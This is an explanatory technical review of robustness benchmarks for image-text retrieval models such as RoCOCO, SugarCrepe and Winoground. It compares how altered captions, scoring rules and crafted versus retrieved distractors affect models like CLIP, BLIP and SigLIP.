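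Recall@1 drops less when the alteration is more visible. At a weight of 1, the altered image would be identical to the original, and even a perfect model would lose half its Recall@1. As the weight falls, the two images become easier to tell apart and the drop rate moves from 50% towards zero. A single result at a weight of 0.9 therefore mostly measures how faint an overlay a model can penalise. For BLIP ViT-B, overlaying a second photo at a tenth of full strength reduced the loss from 50% to 37%.

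No model reached the 50% level on any image set. On Mix at a weight of 0.9, losses ranged from 23% for SAF to 39% for CLIP ViT-B/16, and all 14 models lost more on Mix than on Patch at that weight.

Further training on COCO seems to make BLIP more vulnerable to altered images. The fine-tuned BLIP ViT-L leads its zero-shot version by 6.9 points on the clean test but trails it by 2.4 points on Mix at 0.9. Park and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning overfitted the BLIP models to COCO. With altered captions, however, the fine-tuned ViT-L was less vulnerable, losing 22% on Rand-voca while the zero-shot version lost 36%. If overfitting is the cause, it must harm the model's handling of images more than its handling of captions.

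### What the clean score hid

The drops matter more to someone choosing between models if they also change the order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far the order changed:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moves between the two rankings. The scale is the same as for Kendall's tau, with 1 meaning identical rankings. For example, VSRN is 12th of 14 on the clean test and 5th on Rand-voca, so it contributes 7² = 49 of the total of 242.

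In the 2024 results, clean-test scores correlate at 0.85 with scores on Same-concept, 0.62 with Diff-concept, 0.57 with Danger and 0.47 with Rand-voca. For caption queries with Mix at 0.9, the correlation is 0.91. So the clean score predicts a model's standing well on natural-sounding captions and blended images, and poorly only when the new words are out of place.

Even on Rand-voca, the same four models (both fine-tuned BLIPs, ALBEF and the zero-shot BLIP ViT-L) take the first four places on both tests, and BLIP ViT-L is first on each. Among the other ten, the order tends to reverse, with a correlation of −0.45. Zero-shot BLIP ViT-B falls from 5th to 12th, and the grid version of VSE∞ falls from 7th to last. The correlation is imprecise because it is based on only ten models, several of them closely related, but the individual moves are large. With 5,000 queries, each score has a margin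 of error of about 1.4 points from the random choice of photos.

The clearest case is VSRN against the strongest VSE∞. VSRN is 13 points behind on the clean test but 7 points ahead on Rand-voca. It also leads by 3 points on Diff-concept and 1 point on Danger, but is nearly 3 points behind on Same-concept. The two models also came out level on Chun and colleagues' corrected labels, a test of quite different design, when scored over the whole list of results. Someone who chose VSE∞ over VSRN based on COCO Recall@1 would not have expected either result.

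Whether VSRN is more robust overall depends on the measure. On Rand-voca, it has the lowest drop rate of all 14 models, but its Recall@1 is still 20 points below that of BLIP ViT-L. The two drop rates are also calculated on different sets of photos. VSRN's covers the 53% of photos for which it originally ranked a correct caption first, while BLIP ViT-L's covers 82%, probably including many harder photos for which a correct caption scored only slightly higher than the wrong ones. A fairer comparison would use only photos that both models got right on the clean test. The difference in photos doesn't affect VSRN's lead over VSE∞ on Rand-voca, since that lead is in Recall@1 over all 5,000 photos.

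### Two versions, two scores for BLIP

Park and colleagues report a much smaller headline drop in the 2023 version of the benchmark. BLIP ViT-B fell from 81.9% to 64.5% on Rand-voca, whereas it fell to 48.4% in the 2024 version. The 2023 drop rate was 21%, about half the 2024 rate.

| BLIP ViT-B Recall@1 | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| Rand-voca | 64.5 | 48.4 |
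| Same-concept | 68.7 | 59.3 |
| Diff-concept | 69.2 | 57.3 |
| Danger | 67.8 | 67.8 |

Neither version explains the difference. The review of captions promised in 2023 may have led to new caption sets, which would account for small changes in every model's scores. The other 13 models' scores did change, but by less than 3 points on every set. Those models searched the same captions as BLIP ViT-B, so if revised captions had lowered its score by 16 points, they should have lowered the scores of at least the closely related models by a similar amount. BLIP ViT-L lost 2.3 points and the zero-shot ViT-B lost 0.4. Different weights or a different scoring procedure for BLIP ViT-B would fit the pattern better, but the papers mention no such change, and its clean score is the same in both versions.

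The gap between BLIP ViT-B and ViT-L on Rand-voca is 2 points with the 2023 figure and 16 with the 2024 figure. The 16-point gap would suggest that a larger image network makes a great difference. Park and colleagues also use the 48.4% as the baseline for the improvement they report from their own training method. The 67.8% on Danger may date from the earlier run, because the Danger scores of all 14 models are identical in the two versions. All four of BLIP's results in that run were within 5 points of each other, so the 2024 table isn't good evidence that BLIP ViT-B does far better on Danger than on the other sets.

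Most other findings don't depend on the version. VSE∞ (WSL grid) scores 37.5% on Rand-voca in the 2023 version and 37.6% in the 2024 version, and the zero-shot BLIP ViT-B scores 35.3% and 34.8%. The rank correlations with the clean test barely change either, and are 0.87 for Same-concept and 0.48 for Rand-voca with the 2023 scores. The small shifts in the other models suggest that regenerating the captions can move a score by 2 or 3 points, so differences of that size between two models on a caption set mean little.

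### Why the altered captions rank so high

Park and colleagues propose that the models rely on a few influential words or image regions and give too little weight to the rest. They offer three experiments as evidence: the noun deletions, the captions with two to five random words, and the blanked-out image regions. For the eight models in the deletion test, the table compares the drop rates from the two caption experiments with the 2024 results for replacing one noun.

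| Model | Lowest-influence noun deleted | Noun replaced, Rand-voca | Noun replaced, Same-concept | Two random words replaced | Five random words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 28.1 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 14.4 | 3.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 30.0 | 26.1 | 23.1 | 15.5 | 5.3 |
| BLIP ViT-B, zero-shot | 48.5 | 50.6 | 31.2 | 24.8 | 1.1 |
| BLIP ViT-B | 27.6 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 10.1 | 1.7 |
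| VSRN | 26.8 | 14.6 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 3.2 |
| VSE∞ (region) | 48.3 | 43.6 | 28.0 | 41.5 | 25.6 |
| VSE∞ (grid) | 48.7 | 46.5 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 24.3 |
| VSE∞ (WSL grid) | 44.7 | 43.1 | 24.3 | 39.5 | 21.7 |

The zero-shot BLIP and two of the VSE∞ models lost 48% to 49% in the deletion test, very close to the loss for a model insensitive to the change. This alone is weak evidence of a fault, because a caption missing a noun is often still true of its photo. Replacing a noun usually makes the caption false, so a model that detected the false word should lose much less when a noun is replaced than when one is deleted.

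VSRN's loss falls from 27% with a deletion to 15% on Rand-voca and 10% on Same-concept. For VSE∞, a random dictionary word does nearly as much damage as a deletion, but a familiar word from the same group cuts the loss by more than 40%. These models evidently penalise a wrong word if it often occurs in captions. Zero-shot BLIP follows the same pattern. The two CLIP models lose roughly as much with either kind of replacement as with a deletion, so for them a familiar false word counts little more against a caption than a missing one. These results support Park and colleagues' suggestion in the 2023 version that unfamiliar word combinations are a particular weakness, but the suggestion fits VSE∞ much better than CLIP.

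For the fine-tuned BLIP ViT-B, the 2024 loss on Rand-voca is 13 points higher than the loss from deletion. In six of the other seven models, replacement caused a smaller loss than deletion, and in the seventh its loss was only 2 points higher. The 2023 loss of 21% would put BLIP ViT-B in line with the majority, which is a reason to suspect the 2024 figure but doesn't prove it wrong.

The scrambled captions separate the models more sharply. Replacing five words removes most of a typical caption's meaning, and a careful annotator could not call the result true. With these captions added, VSE∞ (WSL grid) still lost 22% of its Recall@1, and it ranked an altered caption first for 28% of photos. This is the benchmark's least disputable failure. BLIP ViT-B's loss shrank from 10% with two words replaced to 2% with five, so its errors don't come from accepting any caption that contains a suitable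 keyword.

Park and colleagues point out that the broken captions which BLIP ranked first often retain a correct keyword, such as "motorcycle". They are right that this is consistent with reliance on single words. But replacing four words of a ten-word caption leaves six in place, and a caption that had lost all its keywords would seldom rank first in any model that works at all. The examples are also rare, since altered captions came first for only 4% of photos in that test. (ALBEF's results in this experiment are inconsistent. With two words replaced, it lost 5.2 points of Recall@1 while altered captions ranked first for 2.4% of photos, which cannot happen if altered captions cause all the losses. Its clean score may come from a different set-up.)

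In the printed examples from the image experiment, the cosine similarities between the vectors of the original and partly blanked photos range from about 0.94 to above 0.99. Blanking out a boy's face changed the vector more than blanking out the kite did, which could explain why covering the kite did not lower the altered image in the ranking.

The evidence from photos is weaker than the evidence from words. It consists of a few photos for which the altered image had already ranked first, with no others for comparison. The cosine values are also hard to interpret without the gap between the original image and its nearest rival, because if that gap is very small, a similarity of 0.99 can be enough to change the ranking. A closer parallel to the deletion test would place the same patch over high-influence and low-influence regions of many photos and compare how far the scores fall, but neither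 version includes such a test.

### Models released since

The newest models in these tables date from 2022. A limited search found no published RoCOCO scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, whether dual encoders or image-reading assistants. Some later papers test robustness in other ways. For example, Hendriksen, Reinanda and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including CLIP, on retrieval from the photo collections COCO and Flickr30k, but they altered the queries rather than the pool.

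In *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025) cite RoCOCO and test more recent models, including LLaVA, SmolVLM2 and PaliGemma 2, which write captions instead of ranking them. The two researchers degraded photos with blur, heavy compression and other noise, then measured the cosine similarity between sentence vectors of the generated and human captions. LLaVA scored 0.80 on clean NoCaps photos. The lowest score the paper reports is 0.23, under heavy JPEG compression.

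These results need some caution because PaliGemma 2 has a higher similarity on pixelated photos (0.63) than on the two clean collections (0.53 and 0.59). Also, blur and compression remove information but don't give the model a false answer, so a model could cope well with both and still choose the caption with "gun" in place of "umbrella".

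## Whether shortcuts, training or the scoring rule explain the results

RoCOCO's random-word captions often read so oddly that a good language model could reject many of them without seeing the photo. Most of the models Park and colleagues tested lost more accuracy on these captions than on natural-sounding ones, so they evidently made little use of this shortcut. But a model that did use it could score well without connecting words to pictures. Scores can also rise because a model was trained on the same kind of edit as in the test, or fall because the scoring rule is strict.

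### False captions that need no photo

ARO and CREPE, two benchmarks first posted in 2022, test whether a model is sensitive to how the words of a caption fit together. Each pairs a photo with its true caption and false captions that a program made by fixed rules. ARO's program swaps two words or shuffles the word order, producing captions such as "The grass is eating the horse." CREPE's program replaces a word, swaps two words, or adds "no" or "not". A model passes an example if it rates the true caption as most similar to the photo.

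A reader can reject a caption about grass eating a horse without seeing the photo. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could choose the correct caption without the image. Its two text-only models were a grammar checker and Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and each chose the caption it scored higher. On nine of ten existing tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

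If CLIP had been using the same shortcut, it would have scored about as well as the text-only models. Its low scores on ARO and CREPE are therefore still evidence of a weakness. The shortcut does cast doubt on high scores, especially those of models that researchers had trained to do well on these benchmarks. On RoCOCO, too, a model can reject a caption partly because it sounds odd. Such shortcuts can't explain why scores fall, though they could explain why some fall less than others.

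### How SugarCrepe filters its captions

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove the shortcut. They used ChatGPT to write false versions of COCO captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible. Some versions replace an object, an attribute or a relation, some swap two objects or two attributes, and some add an object or an attribute. "A man sitting in front of a laptop computer" becomes "A man standing in front of a laptop computer", for example. The researchers then compared the new captions with the photos by hand and removed any that were still true, a step that RoCOCO's papers don't report. (Changing "child" to "girl" may leave a caption true if the child in the photo is a girl.)

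Even fluent false captions may be slightly less plausible on average than the true ones, so a final step balances the two. For each example, let $T^p$ be the true caption and $T^n$ the false one, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the scores of the grammar checker and Vera. The filter uses the two differences

$$g_1=M_1(T^p)-M_1(T^n),\qquad g_2=M_2(T^p)-M_2(T^n)$$

The true and false captions in each example differ in their grammar and plausibility scores. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each example is a point on a square. Hsieh and colleagues divided the square into 100 by 100 cells and paired each cell with the one directly opposite it through the centre. They then dropped examples at random from the fuller cell of each pair until both held the same number. For example, if the true caption leads by about 0.1 on grammar and 0.3 on plausibility in 40 examples, and the false caption leads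 by the same amounts in 15, the filter keeps 15 of each. After filtering, each text-only model picks the true caption about half the time, and so does any rule that combines only those two scores.

The filtered benchmark has 7,512 examples. Vera and the grammar checker score 49% to 50% on every type of change, while people score 97% to 100%. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 91% when the false caption replaces an object but only 61% when it swaps two objects. The best of the 17 CLIP models reaches 67% on swapped objects.

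Those gaps are large, but they don't change the usual ranking of models much. Hsieh and colleagues compared the 17 models' SugarCrepe scores with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. The correlation was 0.75 for added attributes, 0.78 for swapped objects and above 0.8 for the other five types. Some of the 17 are deliberately small models that do badly on everything, which makes a high correlation more likely. Still, someone who knew only the ImageNet results could have guessed much of the SugarCrepe ranking.

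### What the filter missed

The filter balances two scores, but false captions can differ from true ones in other ways. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks and tried other text-only models on several of them. One was LLaMA 2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, which chose the caption it assigned the higher probability. Another was a captioning model that they trained on web data and then on COCO, but tested on the captions alone. The table shows the percentage of SugarCrepe examples that each model got right, with CLIP for comparison.

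| Change in the false caption | CLIP ViT-B/32, with photo | LLaMA 2, text only | Captioning model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute added | 68.2 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Object added | 77.2 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Relation replaced | 69.2 | 67.4 | 81.6 |
| Object replaced | 90.9 | 46.3 | 71.6 |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
| Objects swapped | 61.4 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
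| Average | 72.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

Length explains LLaMA's results on the first two rows. A language model computes the probability of a caption by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so each extra token lowers the result. Adding an object makes a caption longer, so the false caption usually has the lower probability. In an invented example, a true caption of 10 tokens has a total log-probability of −25, and a false version with four more tokens has −33. The true caption has the higher total, but the false one has the higher average per token (−2.36 against −2.5). LLaMA gets 92% of the added-object examples right with totals and 16% with averages. Both figures are far from 50%, so both scores reflect a difference between the captions that has nothing to do with the photo.

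The choice of filtering model also matters a lot. The grammar checker from SugarCrepe's filter scores 46% on added objects, while closely related models that other researchers trained for different language tasks score 89% and 97%. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that filtering with one model mostly protects a benchmark against that model. They recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, including several of each, and requiring models to match several images and captions at once.

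The object-replacement row is the closest to RoCOCO's edits, and the photo clearly helps there, since CLIP beats the better text-only model by 19 points. Training on COCO raised the captioning model's score on this type from 58.5% to 71.6%, so a model can still gain some of its score by knowing how COCO captions usually read. Running a text-only model on RoCOCO's caption pairs would show how much of each caption set a model could pass from the wording alone. The random-word captions would probably be the easiest.

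### Training on the edits in the test

The ARO paper also proposed a remedy, NegCLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP with altered captions as extra wrong answers. Hsieh and colleagues trained several versions of NegCLIP, each against one type of edit, and tested them on SugarCrepe and on captions they made with the ARO and CREPE rules. The comparison model in the table is CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning on COCO. All values are percentages, and chance is 50%.

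| Edit used in training | Same edit, older rules: ordinary → NegCLIP | Closest SugarCrepe type: ordinary → NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Word replaced | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
| Words swapped | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |
| "No" or "not" added | 61.2 → 99.5 | 85.6 → 85.8 (object or attribute added) |

The negation version is the most extreme case, scoring slightly higher than people on negation (99.3%) but gaining almost nothing over ordinary fine-tuning on replaced and swapped words. CREPE's true captions rarely contain "not", so a model can get nearly everything right by rejecting any caption that contains it. Training against replaced words carried over better, with gains of about 4 points on all three SugarCrepe groups. Those gains are useful but much smaller than the 17-point gain on the matching test.

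Park and colleagues trained BLIP ViT-B in a similar way. For a photo $x$ with caption $c$, they made a corrupted caption $\tilde c$ and added a semantic contrastive loss to BLIP's usual training:

$$L_{SC}=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\cos\big(f_T(\tilde c),f_I(x)\big)+\cos\big(f_T(\tilde c),f_T(c)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f_T$ and $f_I$ are the text and image networks. Lowering the loss during training moves the corrupted caption's vector away from those of the photo and the original caption. A visual contrastive loss does the same for a corrupted photo. Park and colleagues made the corrupted photos with the same blending and patching methods that produced RoCOCO's altered images.

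With both losses, Recall@1 on Rand-voca rose from 48.4% to 68.2%, and the share of photos for which an altered caption ranked first (RSMS) fell from 44.1% to 17.5%. The retrained model scores higher on Rand-voca than the larger BLIP ViT-L. However, the training captions and Rand-voca both take their random words from BERT's vocabulary, and Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to this overlap. The baseline is also in doubt, because the 2023 version reports 64.5% on Rand-voca for the same BLIP model. Measured from that figure, the gain would be under 4 points instead of nearly 20.

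The training procedure and RoCOCO share a measure as well as vocabulary. When training deletes a single word, the second term of the loss is the cosine similarity between the original and shortened captions, which is 1 minus the embedding-influence score. Lowering the loss therefore raises the influence of deleted words, and RoCOCO selects nouns with low influence. The benchmark's nouns are also fixed. They were weak spots for the four models used in the vote, including the original BLIP, but the retrained model may have others. A new vote with the retrained model would be a tougher test.

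The gain shows that a BLIP model can learn to separate these captions from the true ones, so the poor Rand-voca result doesn't reflect a fixed limit of the architecture. Park and colleagues also found that adding the visual loss improved image queries further. That improvement can't come from shared vocabulary, since the visual loss corrupts only photos. But neither result shows that the model now checks each word against the picture. It could still be using a text-only shortcut, having learned to give captions with out-of-place words a low similarity to every photo.

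### Rejecting captions that are still true

Kamath and colleagues reported in 2024 that training models against altered captions also made them reject "hard positives", which are captions that have been reworded without becoming false. If "a man on a couch" becomes "a man on a sofa", a good model should rank both highly for the same photo, but a model that has learned to reject edited text may not. Most of these benchmarks don't measure this side effect, and a benchmark whose edited captions all count as wrong will give higher scores to models that reject edited text.

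Park and colleagues' training recipe seems vulnerable to this problem. It picks each word with a probability of 0.3, then replaces or deletes it with equal probability. If it treats every word independently, about 17% of corrupted ten-word captions will have lost words but gained none, and another 3% won't have changed. Many of the shortened captions are still true of their photos, yet the loss pushes all of them away from those photos. RoCOCO can't detect any harm from this because it has no reworded captions that count as correct.

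In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) examined three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle queries such as "a dog that is not on the grass". One, ConCLIP, gave all negated queries low similarity scores and often returned unrelated images for them. An earlier study had found that ConCLIP gives all negated captions nearly the same embedding, whatever object they exclude.

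Nearly all of NegCLIP's gain over plain CLIP on negated queries came from better ordinary matching, which recall alone does not show. On NegBench, a set of COCO photos with machine-written negated captions, Recall@1 was 24% for CLIP, 26% for ConCLIP and 37% for NegCLIP. Sammani and colleagues then used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to check the top result for each query. It first judged whether the image fitted the non-negated part of the query and, if so, whether the excluded object was absent. CLIP's results passed the first check 47.2% of the time and NegCLIP's 62.0%. They passed both checks 40.3% and 53.1% of the time, respectively. Among results that passed the first check, the excluded object was therefore absent 85% of the time for CLIP and 86% for NegCLIP.

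On 900 shorter, simple queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, ConCLIP passed 31% of the time and plain CLIP passed 45%. Sammani and colleagues also tried to improve CLIP without changing its weights. They trained a simple classifier on the text network's internal values to separate 4,000 captions from negated versions of them, then shifted those values in the "negated" direction whenever a query contained a negation. This raised CLIP's pass rate to 54%. CLIP-CC12M, which other researchers had fine-tuned on 12 million examples, reached 53%. With two smaller versions of the judge, CLIP-CC12M did slightly better on the top result, so the two methods are about level on that measure.

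Another method, *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), starts from a retrieval model's own mistakes. It takes an image or caption that the model wrongly ranked near the top and uses a language model to check that it really is wrong, which is meant to keep unlabelled matches out of the training data. An editing model then corrects only the detail that caused the mismatch. For example, if the query describes a girl in a red shirt on one type of swing and the retrieved photo shows a similar girl on another, the editing model changes the swing. The retrieval model is then trained with the original photo as a wrong answer and the edited one as a right answer.

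Liu and colleagues arrange the training examples in small grids of three images and three captions. Each image has one matching caption in the grid, and the other six pairings count as wrong. An edited item can be the right answer, so a model can't succeed by rejecting everything that looks edited, which is a sensible way to address the problem of hard positives. They report the best Recall@1 among the data-generation methods they compared on COCO and Flickr30k, using 107,000 synthetic examples, 26% to 75% fewer than comparable methods. These gains are on ordinary retrieval, though, and a benchmark with both false edits and harmless rewordings would test the idea more directly.

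### The same similarities under two scoring rules

Winoground, a 2022 benchmark, avoids one common shortcut by using every caption as both a right and a wrong answer. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions, which contain the same words in a different order. A model therefore can't reliably pick the right caption by rejecting the one that sounds odd, because each caption is correct for one of the images.

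Its strictest measure is the group score. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, with the correct pairs on the diagonal. A model passes a group only if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, and each caption scores higher with its own image. For two images and two captions, this means

$$\min(s_{11},s_{22})>\max(s_{12},s_{21})$$

If the four similarities are independent random numbers, each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the two largest. Only one pair is correct, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%.

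Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that this rule hides what models can do. They propose a score that compares complete assignments of captions to images. With two of each, there are only two possible assignments, and the model passes if the correct one has the higher total:

$$s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}$$

Chance is now 50%. To see the difference, suppose image 1 shows a dog chasing a boy and image 2 shows a boy chasing a dog. The similarities in this example are invented.

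| | "A dog chases a boy" | "A boy chases a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (dog chasing boy) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Image 2 (boy chasing dog) | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The model fails the group score because image 2 is more similar to the dog caption than to its own, and the boy caption is more similar to image 1 than to image 2. But it passes the matching score because the similarities in the correct assignment total 0.62, compared with 0.61 in the wrong one.

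The correct pairing has the higher total because any general advantage of one image or caption adds equally to both totals. Image 1 scores higher than image 2 with both captions, perhaps because the people in it are easier to see. Adding 0.05 to both of its similarities would add 0.05 to each total and leave the result unchanged. The matching score therefore measures whether the model responds to word order at all, even if other influences on the similarity are stronger. Those influences can also push the group score below 16.7%. If one image in every group has the higher similarity with both captions, the model fails every group, even though its similarities may contain some correct information about word order.

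Zhu and colleagues found large differences between the two rules. They tested dual encoders, including CLIP and the newer SigLIP, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an assistant that reads images. MMVP-VLM and ColorSwap are benchmarks that also group two images with two captions. All values are percentages.

| Model | Benchmark | Group score | Matching score | Matching score after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
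| CLIP-B16 | Winoground | 7.3 | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| SigLIP-B16 | Winoground | 10.3 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Winoground | 69.8 | 91.4 | not tested |
| SigLIP-B16 | MMVP-VLM | 23.0 | 81.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMVP-VLM | 68.2 | 88.5 | not tested |
| SigLIP-B16 | ColorSwap | 30.3 | 88.0 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | ColorSwap | 91.1 | 97.4 | not tested |

CLIP's Winoground score rises from 7% to 60% under the new rule, but chance under that rule is 50%. SigLIP's 88% on ColorSwap is much better evidence of an ability that the group score hid.

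Zhu and colleagues also say that GPT-4.1's 91.4% is the first Winoground result to exceed the estimated human level of 85.5%. That comparison needs caution because the human figure uses the group score. Anyone who passes a group under that rule also passes it under the matching rule, so people would score at least 85.5% on matching and perhaps more. Zhu and colleagues reply that a model that passes under the matching rule can also learn to pass under the group score, by fine-tuning on the pairing it chose until each chosen pair scores higher than the alternatives. But this relies on knowing in advance that every caption in the group belongs to exactly one image.

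### Why the matching rule doesn't suit search

A search engine can't assume that queries and images match one-to-one. Its queries arrive one at a time, and each may fit several images or none. In the invented example, a search for "a boy chases a dog" returns the photo of a dog chasing a boy. The total over both captions doesn't help the person searching, so the group score is more relevant to search. The matching rule is fair for tasks that are one-to-one, such as pairing a batch of product photos with their descriptions.

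Zhu and colleagues also tried matching without the groups, assigning all the captions in a benchmark to all its images at once. SigLIP-B16 still got 88% on ColorSwap, but its score fell from 67% to 44% on Winoground and from 81% to 40% on MMVP-VLM. Much of the advantage on those two benchmarks therefore came from information about which two images and two captions formed a group. Even this version assumes that each image has its own caption. That assumption fails on COCO, where Chun and colleagues found an average of 8.5 matching images per caption.

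The self-training results don't all depend on the scoring rule, since self-training also helped on benchmarks with one image and several captions, where the group and matching scores are identical. On WhatsUp, which tests spatial relations, the relative gain reached 85.7%. In each round, the model assigns captions to images, keeps the assignments with the clearest lead over the alternatives, and trains on them as if they were correct. Later rounds accept smaller leads. The method never uses the correct answers, but it trains on the test examples. On SugarCrepe, where false captions with an added object are nearly always longer than the true ones, it might reinforce a text-only shortcut instead of improving how the model reads the photo.

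For RoCOCO's image queries, these two rules give the same result. A photo with one true caption and an altered version of that caption is a group of one image and two captions, so under either rule the model passes only if the true caption has the higher similarity to the photo.

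## Whether crafted distractors resemble the ones real searches return

In an ordinary search, the wrong candidates are whatever else is in the collection, and those the model ranks near the top cause the trouble. RoCOCO and SugarCrepe instead use crafted distractors, which are wrong candidates that a benchmark's designers wrote, generated or picked. A model that handles these may still fail on the near-misses in a real collection, and a steep fall on a benchmark could come from a kind of near-miss that searches seldom return. Beňová and colleagues compared crafted and retrieved distractors on the same queries, using SugarCrepe and the older SVO-Probes.

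### Photographs that differ in one role

Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, built SVO-Probes to test whether models understand verbs or rely on the nouns. They took subject-verb-object triplets from the captions of a large web dataset, such as (girl, lie, grass), and paired them with triplets that differ in one element, such as (girl, sit, grass). They then searched Google Images for each triplet, so the distractors are real photographs. Paid workers confirmed that the photos showed all three elements and wrote a sentence for each one. Three people then checked that the sentence for one triplet did not fit the photo for the other, and only 68% of the pairs passed.

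Hendricks and Nematzadeh asked models whether a sentence matches a photo, rather than asking them to rank photos. They point out that a model that scores the right photo 0.91 and the wrong one 0.90 would pass a ranking test even though it accepted a photo that doesn't match. Their best model averaged 69.5%, where chance is 50%, and every model did worst on verbs. The models' errors were mostly accepting pairs that didn't match. On FOIL, an earlier benchmark that replaces one noun in a COCO caption much as RoCOCO does, one model accepted 99% of the true captions but rejected only 12% of the false ones.

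### One query, four sources of wrong answers

Beňová and colleagues randomly chose 100 caption–image pairs from each benchmark and used every caption and every image as a query. They searched the benchmark's own 13,285 images and 10,978 captions for SVO-Probes, and 5,000 COCO images with their 24,789 captions for SugarCrepe.

The researchers tested six models. CLIP, FLAVA, SigLIP2 and BLIP-2 ran as dual encoders. BLIP-2 ran without its usual re-ranking step, so its scores don't represent the full system. The other two models build on Qwen, a family of generative models, but turn each image or text into a single vector. Qwen3-VL-Embed is a published model, and Qwen2.5-VL-FT is the researchers' own adaptation, which they trained on 10,000 COCO pairs.

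Each model returned its ten highest-ranked candidates for every query. On SVO-Probes, people judged whether each candidate was correct, without knowing which model had returned it. The candidates they rejected are retrieved distractors, wrong items that a model ranked near the top of an ordinary search.

The correct item then competed, one at a time, against wrong candidates from four sources: the benchmark's own distractors, ten random items, items that only other models had retrieved, and items that the tested model had retrieved itself. The query and the scoring rule stayed the same throughout. For a query $q$ with correct items $R$ and a set of wrong candidates $N$, the score is

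$$\text{acc}_N(q)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{p\in R}s(q,p)>s(q,c)\Big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the best correct item is more similar to the query than the wrong candidate $c$, and 0 otherwise. If the best correct photo has a similarity of 0.31 and four wrong ones have 0.33, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.25, the score is 75%.

The model's own retrieved distractors aren't a fair test because a wrong photo enters its top ten only if the model gave it a high similarity, so the model is bound to do badly against it. Distractors that only other models retrieved have a milder bias in the opposite direction. They fell outside the tested model's top ten, so they can beat the correct item only when it is also outside the top ten. On SVO-Probes this was possible for 40 to 72 of the 100 queries, depending on the model and direction.

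The table gives the SVO-Probes results as the percentage of wrong candidates that scored below the correct item.

| Model | Caption queries: random | Caption queries: crafted | Caption queries: retrieved by others | Caption queries: retrieved by itself | Image queries: crafted | Image queries: retrieved by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.6 | 86.7 | 77.4 | 23.3 | 87.8 | 76.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.7 | 90.8 | 82.4 | 33.4 | 93.1 | 85.2 |
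| FLAVA | 98.8 | 90.1 | 79.8 | 25.8 | 85.2 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP2 | 98.3 | 89.5 | 79.5 | 37.3 | 94.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-FT | 99.1 | 91.1 | 83.6 | 31.7 | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 99.3 | 95.1 | 85.4 | 40.4 | 95.7 | 88.0 |

Every model scored 6 to 11 points lower against distractors retrieved by other models than against crafted ones, in both directions. The paper's abstract gives 77% for retrieved distractors and 85% for crafted ones, which match the lowest scores in the two conditions but come from different models. Averaged over all six models and both directions, the correct item won 82% of the time against distractors retrieved by other models and 91% against crafted ones, so the crafted distractors caused about half as many errors. Because of the bias just described, the test probably understates how hard retrieved distractors are.

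### How many random candidates ten near-misses are worth

A search fails if even one wrong candidate outranks the correct item, so Beňová and colleagues also measured how often the correct item outranked every distractor in a set. Against ten random items, it came first for 85% to 96% of queries. Against ten distractors that other models had retrieved, it came first for only 45% to 60% of caption queries and 41% to 74% of image queries. It took between 209 and 431 random items to lower the models' scores that far.

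If a model ranked the right scene above each distractor 82% of the time, independently, it would rank it above all ten only 14% of the time. The real figures are several times higher, so the failures must be concentrated in certain queries, where a whole group of similar scenes outranks the right one. SVO-Probes and SugarCrepe report averages over separate pairs, which don't show this clustering.

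The result held up in several checks. Some retrieved distractors might be correct, which would make them look unfairly hard, so the researchers repeated the comparison for image queries using only distractors that all three annotators had rejected. The gap shrank to 4–8 points, and for two of the six models it was no longer significant at the 5% level. When they drew distractors only from each model's top three results, the gap grew to 11–19 points, as one would expect if the highest-ranked mistakes are the hardest.

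On SVO-Probes, the researchers ranked candidates for CLIP, FLAVA and SigLIP2 by the plain dot product. These models find an image's labelled caption noticeably more often with cosine similarity, so the judged lists come from a weaker version of their search. Rescoring the same distractors with cosine similarity left a gap of 6 to 11 points. Removing those that now entered the model's own top ten left a gap of 3 to 9 points, which was significant in four of six cases.

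The study is a preprint. It used only 100 queries in each direction, so most of the individual percentages have a margin of error of 3 to 6 points. Three people judged the image-query lists of the four dual encoders, but one of the authors judged all the other lists alone. The direction of the gap is well supported, since it is the same for all six models and under the stricter labels, but the gap's exact size is less certain.

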